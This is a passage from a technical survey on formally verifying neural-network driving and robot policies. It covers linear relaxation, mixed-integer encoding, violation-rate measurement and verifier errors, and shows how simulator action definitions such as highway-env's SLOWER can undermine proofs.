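Linear relaxation does this by bounding each neuron with straight-line functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers. If a neuron is always active or always inactive in the region, its ReLU is already a straight line. If its sum $z$ can range from a negative number $l$ to a positive number $u$, the verifier encloses the bend between two lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

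Any slope $\alpha$ in that range gives a valid lower line, but some slopes give much better bounds. Suppose idle leads left by $\text{ReLU}(d) - 0.5d + 0.1$, with $d$ between −1 and 1. The smallest lead is 0.1, at $d = 0$. With a slope of 0, the lower bound on the lead is $-0.5d + 0.1$, which drops to −0.4 at $d = 1$ and so doesn't prove the requirement. With a slope of 0.5, the $d$ terms cancel and the bound is 0.1, which does prove it.

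If no choice of slopes is good enough, the verifier can split on the neuron. In the example, the lead is $0.5d + 0.1$ where the neuron is active and $-0.5d + 0.1$ where it is inactive. Neither case contains a bend, and the lead is at least 0.1 in both. Branch and bound repeats this procedure, bounding the lead, setting aside the cases it has proved, and splitting the others again.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in 2025 and 2026, works this way. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), it tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, accounts for each split when computing the bounds, and runs many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

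A failed proof without branching means only that the bounds were too loose. If the verifier branches, its search on a ReLU network eventually ends in a proof or a counterexample, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Branching made a large difference in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report that SuperSimple, which used linear relaxation without branching, proved 54 of the ACAS Xu properties within the time limit. The three leading tools on that benchmark, which all use branch and bound, proved 139.

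### Exact encoding as mixed-integer constraints

The remaining method describes the network exactly and passes the description to a general optimisation program. Weighted sums are linear equations already. For each ReLU, the engineer adds a variable $a$ that can only be 0 or 1. If $z$ is the neuron's sum, $y$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ are valid bounds on $z$, the constraints are

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le u\,a, \quad y \le z - l\,(1 - a).$$

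When $a = 1$, the constraints force $y = z$, so the neuron is active. When $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$, so it is inactive. The constraints therefore allow exactly the values that the real neuron can produce.

The solver can then search for a counterexample. It can also maximise the score for left minus the score for one other action, which gives the largest possible difference and an input that produces it. The bounding methods give only an upper bound on this difference.

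All these constraints are linear, but the formula for the RSS safe distance contains squared speeds. Checking a requirement that includes this distance therefore means either covering the relevant situations with boxes or using a tool such as NCubeV, which accepts polynomial conditions.

The 0-or-1 variables make the problem slow to solve. With $n$ of them, there are up to $2^n$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network. Isac and colleagues describe the same exponential growth in verifiers that use linear programming and split on one ReLU at a time. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

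In practice, verifiers rarely have to check every combination of active and inactive neurons. Interval bounds or linear relaxation often show that many neurons stay active, or stay inactive, throughout the input region, and those neurons need no splitting. A wider region leaves more neurons undecided, so a network that is easy to check on a small region can be infeasible to check on a large one.

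### A highway motion predictor in 2017

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) describes an early application to driving. The network suggests how the ego vehicle should move on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the ego vehicle's recent speeds, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. It outputs a probability distribution over sideways velocity and forward acceleration, so it does not choose from a list of actions.

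The safety requirement was that the network must not suggest a large leftward velocity when there is a vehicle on the left. The researchers first checked that the training data contained no examples of this behaviour. They then encoded the network as mixed-integer constraints and had the solver maximise the mean sideways velocity over all situations with a vehicle on the left. They repeated this for networks of several sizes on a 12-core machine:

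| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Highest mean leftward velocity | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5.4 s |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 549.1 s |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28.2 s |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 645.9 s |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 13,351.2 s |
| 4 × 60 | Not found before the time limit | – |
| 4 × 60 | Proved never to exceed 3 m/s | 11,059.8 s |

Going from 40 to 50 neurons per layer multiplied the time by about 20. Factors other than size also matter, since the 4 × 25 network took far less time than the smaller 4 × 20 one.

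For the largest network, the solver could not find the maximum, but it could prove a limit of 3 m/s. To find the maximum, it has to lower its upper bound until it meets the best value found, whereas it can prove the limit as soon as the upper bound drops below 3 m/s. The result is weak, however, because it still allows the car to move towards the neighbouring vehicle at up to 3 m/s, fast enough to cross a 3.5-metre lane in about 1.2 seconds.

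Cheng and colleagues found that not all of the networks met the safety requirement, even though they had learned from the same data. Removing risky driving from that data was therefore not enough to keep a network from suggesting it.

### The mean of a mixture

The requirement in this study is flawed whichever solver is used. The network outputs a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several bell curves, and the proof limits only the mean of the whole mixture.

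Suppose the mixture has two equally likely modes, one at +3 m/s (left) and one at −3 m/s (right). The mean is

$$0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times (-3) = 0.$$

This output satisfies any positive limit on the mean but assigns half of the probability to a fast move left. If each bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s, the probability of a leftward velocity above 2 m/s is almost exactly 50%.

How much this matters depends on the software that uses the prediction. A car that followed the mean would stay in its lane, while one that sampled from the mixture would move left about half the time.

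A stricter requirement could limit the mean of each bell curve separately. Such a network usually outputs these means directly, in which case the solver can maximise them one at a time with the same encoding. This would raise false alarms about bell curves with almost no weight, so the engineer would also have to exclude those. The requirement could instead limit the total probability above some velocity, but that involves the bell-curve formula, which is not linear.

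A policy that selects actions by argmax does not have this problem. If its probability is split evenly between left and right, it selects one of them, and a comparison of scores applies to that action.

### A parking agent

In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues checked a policy that parks a simulated Audi. Its inputs are 61 distance measurements from a lidar (a laser scanner) and some signals from the car, over the last five time steps. It outputs continuous values for throttle, brake and steering. Reverse is its only discrete output, because the requirements treat it as true or false.

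The team used Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits, to look for dangerous outputs in three scenes. In one scene, where another vehicle is standing behind the car, Marabou confirmed that the policy does not reverse with a throttle of 0.75 or more, or between 0.05 and 0.5. All six requirements of this kind held when the sensor data had no noise.

The verification covered only one recorded input per scene, so running the network once on each input would have shown the same thing. The paper leaves ranges of inputs to future work. The two requirements on reversing also leave a gap, because neither covers a throttle of 0.6.

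The team then added random noise to the lidar data and repeated each check 1,000 times. In one set of runs, the policy accelerated hard to the left in 11% of cases. At higher noise levels, the car often stayed still. These figures come from sampling, so they estimate how often the policy fails under that kind of noise but do not rule out failures.

### Camera images and changing weather

A camera image has thousands of input values, and most points in a large box around it look like static rather than a road. Two recent studies avoided this problem by describing the images with far fewer numbers. In both, the output is a continuous steering value.

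Parameshwaran and Wang attached their image generator to the front of the steering network, so that the verifier had to cover 8 numbers instead of 5,120 pixels. On clean images, α,β-CROWN proved all five requirements for both steering networks they tested, each in under a second. Comparable checks on the pixels took 3 to 5 seconds. When the brightness could vary by up to 50% in either direction, the larger network failed two of the five requirements, including the requirement to steer in the correct direction. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera image may not be among them.

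Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, needed only one number per location. They rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended the two images:

$$x(s) = x_{\text{clear}} + s\,(x_{\text{condition}} - x_{\text{clear}}), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the disturbance. The verifier used linear relaxation to bound how far the steering could drift from its clear-weather value, with the range of $s$ split into 16 pieces. With four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the permitted drift, so the proof would have failed. Because a single varying input keeps the problem small, the verifier could handle networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs, far more than the 240 in the largest network that Cheng and colleagues tested.

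The team compared the proofs with simulated drives. The two agreed in all six cases with fog, night or low sun on a highway, and in four out of six on a road with tighter corners. In the other two cases, the car stayed in its lane during the drives, which kept the strength of the condition constant along the whole road. The proof failed because the verifier allowed the strength to change from one location to the next, and some combinations did push the average steering too far.

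The bounds also revealed problems at strengths that had not been tested in any drive. One network's average steering drift was 0.37 times the limit in low sun at full strength but 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60. But the network also left its lane in the drives at full strength, where the drift was within the limit, so the calculation does not fully explain the failure. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one differs from an image of thinner fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

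None of these driving studies compares action scores, but their methods can be applied to policies with discrete actions. The verifier would bound the difference between two actions' scores instead of a steering value.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

ACAS Xu is a useful yardstick because it also chooses by comparing scores. Its 186 benchmark queries originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all of them with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Larger networks remain harder, as these results from Ladner and colleagues show:

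| Benchmark | Network size | Inputs | Average time limit | Most queries solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million parameters | 784 or 3,072 | 30 s | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be verifiable | Seven-layer convolutional networks | 3,072 or more | 360 s | 38 of 60 |

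The last two benchmarks were designed to be difficult. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 benchmark and left out queries that basic linear relaxation could prove. In the benchmark of classifiers trained to be verifiable, six in ten queries had previously taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds or exceeded its 1,000-second limit. On a full set of 60,000 queries about the same networks, about 5% exceeded that limit.

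These success rates do not transfer directly to driving policies. An image query usually lets each pixel change slightly around one picture, and some queries about a network with 138 million parameters change only one pixel. A driving requirement, by contrast, can let distances and speeds vary across their whole range. A policy with 27 inputs may be small by these standards, but many of its ReLUs will be undecided if the requirement leaves most of the surrounding traffic unconstrained.

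### Mistakes in verifiers

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from nnenum that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, had none and came second overall.

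Some tools report "unsat" without a proof. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for extreme values, and returns "unsat" if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developers describe these results as high-confidence but unsound, so an engineer who needs a guarantee has to check how a tool reaches its result.

A counterexample is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on it. To make proofs checkable too, some verifiers record every split and, for each final case, a short calculation that combines the constraints into a contradiction. In one case from Isac and colleagues' small network, the calculation produces a sum that must equal 0 but can be at most −2. A separate, simpler program can check these records, so people don't have to trust the verifier.

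Such records can become very large. Isac and colleagues' method for removing unnecessary steps cut the records' size by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. The competition does not yet require these records, but its organisers name them as a longer-term goal.

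## Measuring how much of the input space breaks a requirement

A requirement such as "if an obstacle is close on the left, never turn left" restricts only one measurement and leaves the rest open, including the other obstacles, the target and the speed. A trained network nearly always breaks a rule this broad somewhere, perhaps only at an odd combination of sensor readings. Corsi and colleagues point out that verifiers then typically report only that the requirement fails. A network that turns left at one input in a million therefore gets the same result as one that turns left at half of them.

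They therefore measure the violation rate, which is the share of the region's volume in which the network breaks the requirement:

$$\text{VR} = \frac{\text{volume of } \{x \in X : \text{the requirement fails at } x\}}{\text{volume of } X}.$$

The violation rate depends on the region as well as the policy. If a region covers gaps from 0 to 100 metres and the policy selects a forbidden action whenever the gap is below 10 metres, the rate is 10%. If the engineer extends the region to 200 metres and the policy behaves correctly in the added part, the rate drops to 5%, although the policy has not changed. So rates can be compared only between policies checked on the same region.

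*Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification* (2020) averages the violation rate over several requirements. This gives one number per policy, but an average of 10% could mean 10% on each of three requirements or 30% on one and zero on the others.

### The ProVe algorithm

ProVe combines interval bounds with splitting, and also adds up the boxes in which the policy breaks the requirement. For the rule "never left", it works as follows:

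1. Split the region into boxes and bound each action score in each box.
2. Label a box proved if some other action's lowest possible score is above left's highest.
3. Label it violated if left's lowest possible score is above the highest of every other action.
4. Label it undecided if the ranges overlap too much for either conclusion, then split it and try again.
5. Stop when no undecided boxes remain or the boxes reach a minimum size. Add up the violated volume and divide by the volume of the region.

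Take a hypothetical policy with one input $d$ between 0 and 1, where left scores $d$ and idle always scores 0.8. The policy selects left when $d$ is above 0.8, so the true violation rate is 20%. ProVe would start like this:

| Box | Range of left's score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.25 | Proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.5 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | Undecided |

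At this point the rate could be anything from 0 to 25%. Halving the last box leaves 0.75 to 0.875 undecided and shows that every input from 0.875 to 1 violates the requirement, so the rate is at least 12.5%. Another split raises the lower limit to 18.75%. If ProVe stops early, the undecided volume shows how far off the result could be.

The minimum box size prevents endless splitting along the boundary between two actions. For a robot with a laser scanner, Corsi and colleagues set this size to the scanner's precision.

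ProVe handles many boxes in parallel on a graphics processor. On 15 standard aircraft properties, it took 1,163 seconds in total, while Neurify, an older verifier with tighter bounds, took 25,527. ProVe was slower on four of the 15, all of which Neurify finished in under two minutes.

### The aircraft experiment

Corsi and colleagues tested whether the violation rate reflects safety by comparing six aircraft collision-avoidance networks, all of which had reached the maximum reward in training. They measured each network's violation rate on two rules, which forbid turning left when an intruder is close on the left and turning right when one is close on the right. They also included a network that met all 15 standard properties.

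| Network | Violation rate on the two rules | Collision estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 50% | 14.21% |
| 2 | About 40% | 9.34% |
| 3 | About 30% | 8.22% |
| 4 | About 20% | 5.04% |
| 5 | About 10% | 3.71% |
| 6 | About 5% | 0.72% |
| Meets all 15 properties | Not reported | 0.56% |

Networks that were indistinguishable by reward differed on the two simple rules, and the best of the six came close to the network that met all 15 properties. Writing those 15 properties takes much more knowledge of the task than writing the two rules.

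However, the researchers estimated collisions by comparing the networks' actions with the correct actions in an existing dataset of safety-critical situations, rather than by counting simulated crashes. A network that turns towards a nearby intruder does badly on both the violation rate and the collision estimate, so the two measures are partly bound to agree. The table also has only one network per level, so it does not show how much the collision estimate varies between networks with the same violation rate.

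### Robots with the same success rate

The same paper tracks a small wheeled robot during training. The robot has to reach a target without a map and can turn left, turn right or go straight. Its violation rate was low at first because it had not yet learned the task and mostly stayed still or circled. The rate was also low midway through training, when the robot had learned to reach its target. Later the rate became unstable, and policies with the same success rate had clearly different violation rates. Safety got worse towards the end, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to the robot learning shorter and riskier paths.

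An engineer choosing between equally successful policies can therefore use the violation rate as a second criterion. It can't be the only criterion, because a car that always brakes satisfies every rule against changing lanes or accelerating. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022), which uses verification to choose between navigation policies, checks for infinite loops as well as collisions. A loop keeps the robot from reaching its target, and finding one involves checking several consecutive decisions.

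### Violation rate and the probability of failure

Corsi and colleagues also claim that the violation rate is an upper bound on the actual probability of failure. Their evidence comes from CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart balances a pole. They plotted the states the policy visited over 10,000 episodes next to the states in which it broke a safety requirement, and the violations were in areas the policy rarely visited.

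This supports the claim for that policy, but the claim doesn't hold in general. A policy with a violation rate of 5% by volume breaks the requirement in 40% of its decisions if it makes 40% of them in the violating region.

A policy's own behaviour can produce such a concentration. For example, a requirement might forbid the car from selecting IDLE when the gap ahead is below 60 metres. A hypothetical policy brakes at every gap up to 57 metres, selects IDLE between 57 and 60, and accelerates beyond that. It violates the requirement in only 3 of the 60 metres, or 5%. But behind a slower vehicle, the car tends to settle in those 3 metres, because it brakes when closer and speeds up when further away.

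The violation rate also doesn't measure how often the policy fails. Following at 58 metres instead of 60 will rarely cause a crash, and the rate leaves out crashes in situations the requirement doesn't cover.

As with policies that sample, the risk adds up over a drive. If each decision independently has a 5% chance of violating the requirement, the chance of at least one violation in 40 decisions is 87%.

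*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) more carefully interprets the violation rate as the probability of a violation when inputs are drawn uniformly from the region. This is true by definition, but inputs in traffic are not uniformly distributed.

### Weighting by the situations a policy meets

To find how often a policy breaks a requirement in use, an engineer has to weight each input by how often the policy meets it. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the inputs that the policy meets within the region, and $V$ is the violating part, then the frequency of violations is

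$$F = \int_V p(x)\,dx.$$

The violation rate is the special case in which $p$ is the same everywhere in the region.

The simplest way to estimate $F$ is to record the inputs from many drives and count how often the policy breaks the requirement. Measuring rare violations this way requires a lot of data. If 3,000 independent decisions include no violation, the true frequency could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence. Consecutive decisions in one drive are not independent, so the data has to come from many separate drives.

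The recordings also go out of date when the policy changes. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) emphasises that a policy shapes the situations it encounters. A retrained car that keeps longer gaps will meet different traffic from its predecessor, so its engineers need new recordings.

If the engineer can write $p$ as a formula, a verifier can bound $F$ instead of estimating it. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) computes lower and upper bounds on such probabilities and tightens them by splitting the inputs. Its method cut the time on several benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also computes a guaranteed range, and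 concentrates its samples near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. Both guarantees hold only for the stated distribution, so their practical value depends on how well that distribution describes real traffic.

A partial solution is to leave out inputs that can never occur. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) does this for policies with a memory, whose actions depend on earlier observations. Its method, RNN-ProVe, trains a second network to recognise memory states that the policy can reach, and counts violations only among those. In a small grid world, sampling all memory states uniformly gave a violation rate of 23.87%, while RNN-ProVe gave 1.42%, close to the 1.44% from a much slower exact calculation. Almost all of the violations found by uniform sampling were in memory states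 that the policy could not reach.

RNN-ProVe still weights every reachable memory state equally, however often it occurs. It is also imprecise for rare violations. In the largest grid, it estimated a violation rate of 0.79% with a possible error of 2.61 percentage points.

### Counting and sampling

Measuring the violation rate exactly is harder than finding one counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* proves that the task is #P-complete, which puts it among counting problems with no known efficient algorithm. Its exact method uses a verifier to check whether each box of inputs contains any that break the requirement and any that satisfy it. If the box contains both, the method splits it in half and checks each half. This took 234 minutes for one network with two inputs and 64 neurons. With five inputs, the method did not finish within 24 hours.

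The same paper introduces a faster method called CountingProVe. It repeatedly splits the region so that half the sampled violations fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. When the remaining region is small enough, it counts the violations exactly and scales the result up to the full region. Repeating this many times gives a lower limit on the violation rate that is correct with high probability, and counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. For the two-input network, CountingProVe took 42 minutes to return a range of 19.7% to 22.6%, which contains the exact rate of 20.78%.

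ε-ProVe is a later method from Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*. It splits the region as ProVe does but replaces the interval bounds with sampling. In each box it runs the network on 3,500 random inputs and labels the box safe if all of them satisfy the requirement. A safe box can therefore still contain violations, but with 99.9% confidence they make up at most 0.5% of its volume.

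Results for one ACAS Xu network on property $\phi_2$ show how these methods compare with plain random sampling:

| Method | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| CountingProVe | Violation rate between 0.45% and 5.01% | 246 minutes |
| ε-ProVe | 97.47% of the volume labelled safe, in 2,462 boxes | 26.9 seconds |
| One million random inputs | Violation rate of about 0.75% | 0.6 seconds |

The times come from two different computers, but that hardly matters at this scale. Random sampling has a statistical guarantee as well. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error from $n$ independent samples is, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, no more than

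$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For a million samples and 99% confidence, this is 0.16 percentage points, so sampling gives a much narrower range than CountingProVe in a fraction of the time. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in running time for ProVe in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*. For a robot with discrete actions, ProVe took 157 seconds to compute an average violation rate of 76.53%, while 10,000 random samples gave 76.17% in 0.06 seconds.

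An engineer who only wants the rate should therefore usually sample. Verification is worth the extra time when violations may be too rare for samples to find, or when the engineer needs a proof that there are none. Methods that return boxes also show where in the input space the violations are.

Research since then has mostly aimed at finding those boxes faster. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) presents RF-ProVe, which trains a set of decision trees on sampled inputs, uses their branches as candidate boxes and refines those boxes with more samples. The 2026 survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP, which computes sound bounds. On a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the unsafe volume in 66 seconds, ε-ProVe 85% in 260 seconds and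 PREMAP 79% in 656 seconds. RF-ProVe's boxes had an error of 0.3%, while PREMAP's had none. On a simulated moon landing, ε-ProVe was about five times as fast as RF-ProVe at similar coverage.

### Training against violations

Sampling is fast enough for a training program to measure violations while the policy is still learning. Safe reinforcement learning usually penalises a robot when it collides, so the robot has to collide many times to learn what to avoid. Marchesini and colleagues instead apply a penalty whenever the robot enters a region covered by a requirement. The program samples inputs from that region, runs the current network on them, and subtracts from the reward the fraction of samples for which the network chooses a forbidden action. After a collision, the program also adds a requirement that forbids the same action in a small box around that situation.

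The researchers then used ProVe to check the trained policies against three rules, which forbid driving forward, left or right into a nearby obstacle. The sum of the three violation rates was 69% lower than with ordinary training when the obstacles moved, but only 10% lower when they were fixed. The rates for individual rules did not always improve as much as the sum. With moving obstacles, the rate for driving forward was nearly three times as high as under another method that limits the total collision cost during training.

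In an unfamiliar simulated environment, the new policies had a collision cost of 17.9, compared with 52.0 for policies trained the ordinary way. They also reached fewer targets, 7.7 on average instead of 10.0. The method that limits collision cost had a similar cost, 18.2, but reached only 2.5 targets.

Training can also improve a policy only on the requirements it covers. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021) applied safety training to a surgical robot and reduced the mean violation rate from 27% to 3.07%. Policies trained on only some of the requirements had no violations of those, but much higher violation rates on the others. A driving policy's low violation rate on "never move left when a car is alongside" is therefore weak evidence that it obeys a braking rule, especially if training penalised only violations of the lane-change rule.

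Another approach is to train the policy more in situations where it broke a requirement. In *Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain*, Marzari, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew a small box around each situation that led to a violation and started some later training episodes from inside these boxes. They verified navigation policies in three of these boxes. In the box with the most violations, the violation rate fell from 0.59% to 0.22% with one training algorithm but rose from 0.8% to 1% with another. The boxes came from the new method's own training runs, so the comparison favours policies that had trained in similar situations.

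*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies region-finding to a different kind of network, which learns which states a system can stay safe from. Earlier training of such networks relied on scattered counterexamples. The new method samples states, marks those where the network breaks its safety conditions, and trains decision trees to find regions where these failures are common. It aims to cover a chosen fraction of the failing volume, so training can correct whole regions at once. One of the safety conditions applies over time and requires that a state the network marks as safe not lead to one it marks as unsafe.

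## What the selected action does when the car carries it out

A policy that never breaks the rule "brake when the gap is too short" selects the action named brake at every input where the gap is too short. The car slows down only if the low-level controller turns that action into braking. With the policies supplied for the ABZ 2025 case study, the controller could accelerate the car instead.

### The brake action that speeds the car up

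In the written ABZ specification, braking always slows a moving car. Prebet and colleagues inspected the supplied policies by hand and found that they instead used the target-speed actions described earlier, which the simulator calls DiscreteMetaAction, with targets from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 5. In their example, the car drives at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s. Selecting brake lowers the target to 15 m/s, so the car accelerates to 15 m/s.

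The controller's formula appears in Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*. The acceleration it commands is the difference between target and actual speed, divided by 0.6 seconds:

$$a = \frac{v_{\text{target}} - v}{0.6}.$$

With a target of 20 m/s, the car in the example would accelerate at 16.7 m/s². The brake action halves this to 8.3 m/s², so the car still speeds up.

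A verifier could correctly prove that brake has the highest score throughout a region that contains this situation, but the proof covers only how the network's inputs determine its scores. Whether the car speeds up or slows down also depends on its old target speed, which the network never receives because it is not among the five values that the simulator reports for each vehicle. Two cars can therefore have identical observations and both select brake, yet one slows from 10 to 5 m/s because its old target was 10, while the other speeds up to 15 because its old target was higher. In this set-up, brake slows the car only if the old target was less than 5 m/s above the current speed, and comparing scores cannot check that condition.

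Prebet and colleagues removed the mismatch by switching to another setting, DiscreteAction, and training a new network. Each action now directly sets the acceleration to full braking, zero or full acceleration. With the default range in the Farama Foundation's documentation, these are −5, 0 and 5 m/s². Brake therefore slows a moving car regardless of what the policy selected before. However, the new network was unsafe for other reasons.

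DiscreteAction takes the lowest and highest acceleration as input. Prebet and colleagues warn that if an engineer enters a list of actions instead, the simulator spaces the accelerations evenly between the first two entries. Entering −5, 0, 5 would therefore produce −5, −2.5 and 0, so the idle action would brake gently and the accelerate action would hold the speed. The simulated brakes always deliver full deceleration, whereas the specification allows for weaker braking, so the network learns to rely on a stopping distance that the specified car may not achieve.

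### One name, several effects

The example from Prebet and colleagues has a different result in the simulator's current code. SLOWER now finds the allowed speed closest to the car's actual speed and sets the target one step below it, instead of stepping down from the old target. At 10 m/s, with the list from 0 to 40, the new target is 5 m/s and the car slows.

But the default list contains only 20, 25 and 30 m/s. At 10 m/s, the closest allowed speed is 20 m/s and there is no lower step, so SLOWER sets the target to 20 m/s and the car accelerates. Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.action* confirms that DiscreteMetaAction uses this code.

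*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines the same action names in yet another way. It measures every speed change from the car's current speed, and its idle action keeps that speed. The table compares the definitions for a car driving at 10 m/s with an old target of 20 m/s.

| Set-up | Brake or SLOWER | IDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Written ABZ specification | Brakes | Keeps 10 m/s |
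| ABZ policies as Prebet and colleagues describe them | Accelerates to 15 m/s | Accelerates to 20 m/s |
| Current highway-env, speeds from 0 to 40 m/s | Slows to 5 m/s | Accelerates to 20 m/s |
| Current highway-env, default speeds | Accelerates to 20 m/s | Accelerates to 20 m/s |
| DiscreteAction | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Keeps 10 m/s |
| Yan and colleagues | Slows by a fixed step | Keeps 10 m/s |

The default list also limits what a perfect policy could achieve. No action sets a target below 20 m/s, so a car that selects SLOWER at every step still hits a stationary vehicle in its lane at about 20 m/s. A correct proof that the policy always selects SLOWER when the car ahead is stationary would therefore not show that the car avoids a collision.

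Rounding to the closest allowed speed can make a slightly faster car brake much less hard. At 27.4 m/s the closest allowed speed is 25 m/s, so SLOWER sets the target to 20 m/s and the controller commands a deceleration of 12.3 m/s². At 27.6 m/s the closest allowed speed is 30 m/s, so the target becomes 25 m/s and the commanded deceleration is 4.3 m/s², about a third as much.

### Lane changes that the software rejects or redirects

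*Lane Change Decision-Making through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ghimire, Roy Choudhury and Lagudu, 2021), a student replication project, uses a network to choose between staying in lane, moving left and moving right. If the network chooses a lane change, the low-level controller predicts the paths of the ego vehicle and of the cars in the target lane, assuming that those cars keep their speed and lane. If the paths come closer than a set threshold, the controller rejects the lane change and the car continues as before.

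A rejected "left" therefore means "stay". Rejections can't break a rule that forbids moving left, because they only make the car move left less often. They can break a rule that requires moving left, for example to get round a broken-down lorry, because the controller can keep the car in the blocked lane even when the policy selects left at every step, as the proof guarantees. Stopping in time then depends on the separate rule-based software that controls the car's speed.

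Highway-env can drop a lane change too. If its code judges that the car cannot reach the new lane from its present position, the target lane stays the same and the simulator gives no warning. The code also counts lanes from the current target lane, not from the lane the car is in. Suppose a car is halfway from lane 3 to lane 2, with lane 1 on the far left, when the policy makes its next decision:

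- IDLE, FASTER and SLOWER all let the move into lane 2 continue.
- LANE_LEFT sets the target to lane 1, if the car can reach it, so the car crosses two lanes in one movement.
- LANE_RIGHT sets the target back to lane 3 and cancels the manoeuvre.

If another car appears in lane 2 at that moment, a policy that obeys "never LANE_LEFT when a car is alongside" can select IDLE and still steer into it. LANE_RIGHT would reverse the lane change, but a rule against moving right might forbid that. The 29 inputs to Yan and colleagues' network include the information needed to distinguish these cases, such as the target lane, the desired speed and whether the car is near the line between two lanes.

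In some designs, a component other than the policy chooses the direction. For example, a policy might have a single action, "change lane", while a planner picks the side with more room. A rule that the policy must never select "change lane" when a car is on the left would also ban safe moves to the right. Without that rule, nothing in the network's scores prevents a move to the left, so the planner itself needs checking. The driving model in *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) similarly decides only about speed, while the route instruction from the navigation system supplies the direction.

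### How long an action lasts

The policy cannot withdraw an action before its next decision. Suppose the ego vehicle holds its speed and the car ahead, driving at the same speed, starts to brake at 5 m/s² just after the decision. After $t$ seconds the gap has shrunk by

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 5 \times t^2 \text{ metres}.$$

The lost distance is 0.6 metres after half a second, 2.5 metres after one second and 10 metres after two. If the policy has selected an acceleration of 5 m/s² instead, the loss doubles. The closing speed has also grown by the next decision, and braking off the added speed takes more distance than the car has already lost.

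Bombarda and colleagues ran the same policies at one and at two decisions per second, so a requirement has to match the rate the car will use. With the values from the earlier RSS example, a braking rule proved for two decisions per second sets the safe distance 28.75 metres too short if the policy makes only one.

A lane change can last longer than the interval between decisions, so the safety software by Bombarda and colleagues does not intervene again until the car has finished changing lanes. If the lane change takes 3 seconds and a car behind in the new lane is travelling 10 m/s faster, that car gains 30 metres before the lane change ends. A region that covers only the cars alongside when the action is selected would not include that car.

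### The same action in different traffic

Even an action with a fixed effect and duration can be safe in one situation and dangerous in the next. A car travelling at 25 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 metres to stop. If it is 100 metres from a stationary vehicle and selects IDLE for one second, it has 75 metres left and can still stop. Selecting IDLE again leaves 50 metres, which is too short to stop. A rule that forbids IDLE only below 62.5 metres permits this second choice, because the gap is still 75 metres when the car makes it. The rule must forbid IDLE below 87.5 metres, which is the stopping distance plus the distance the car covers before it can choose again.

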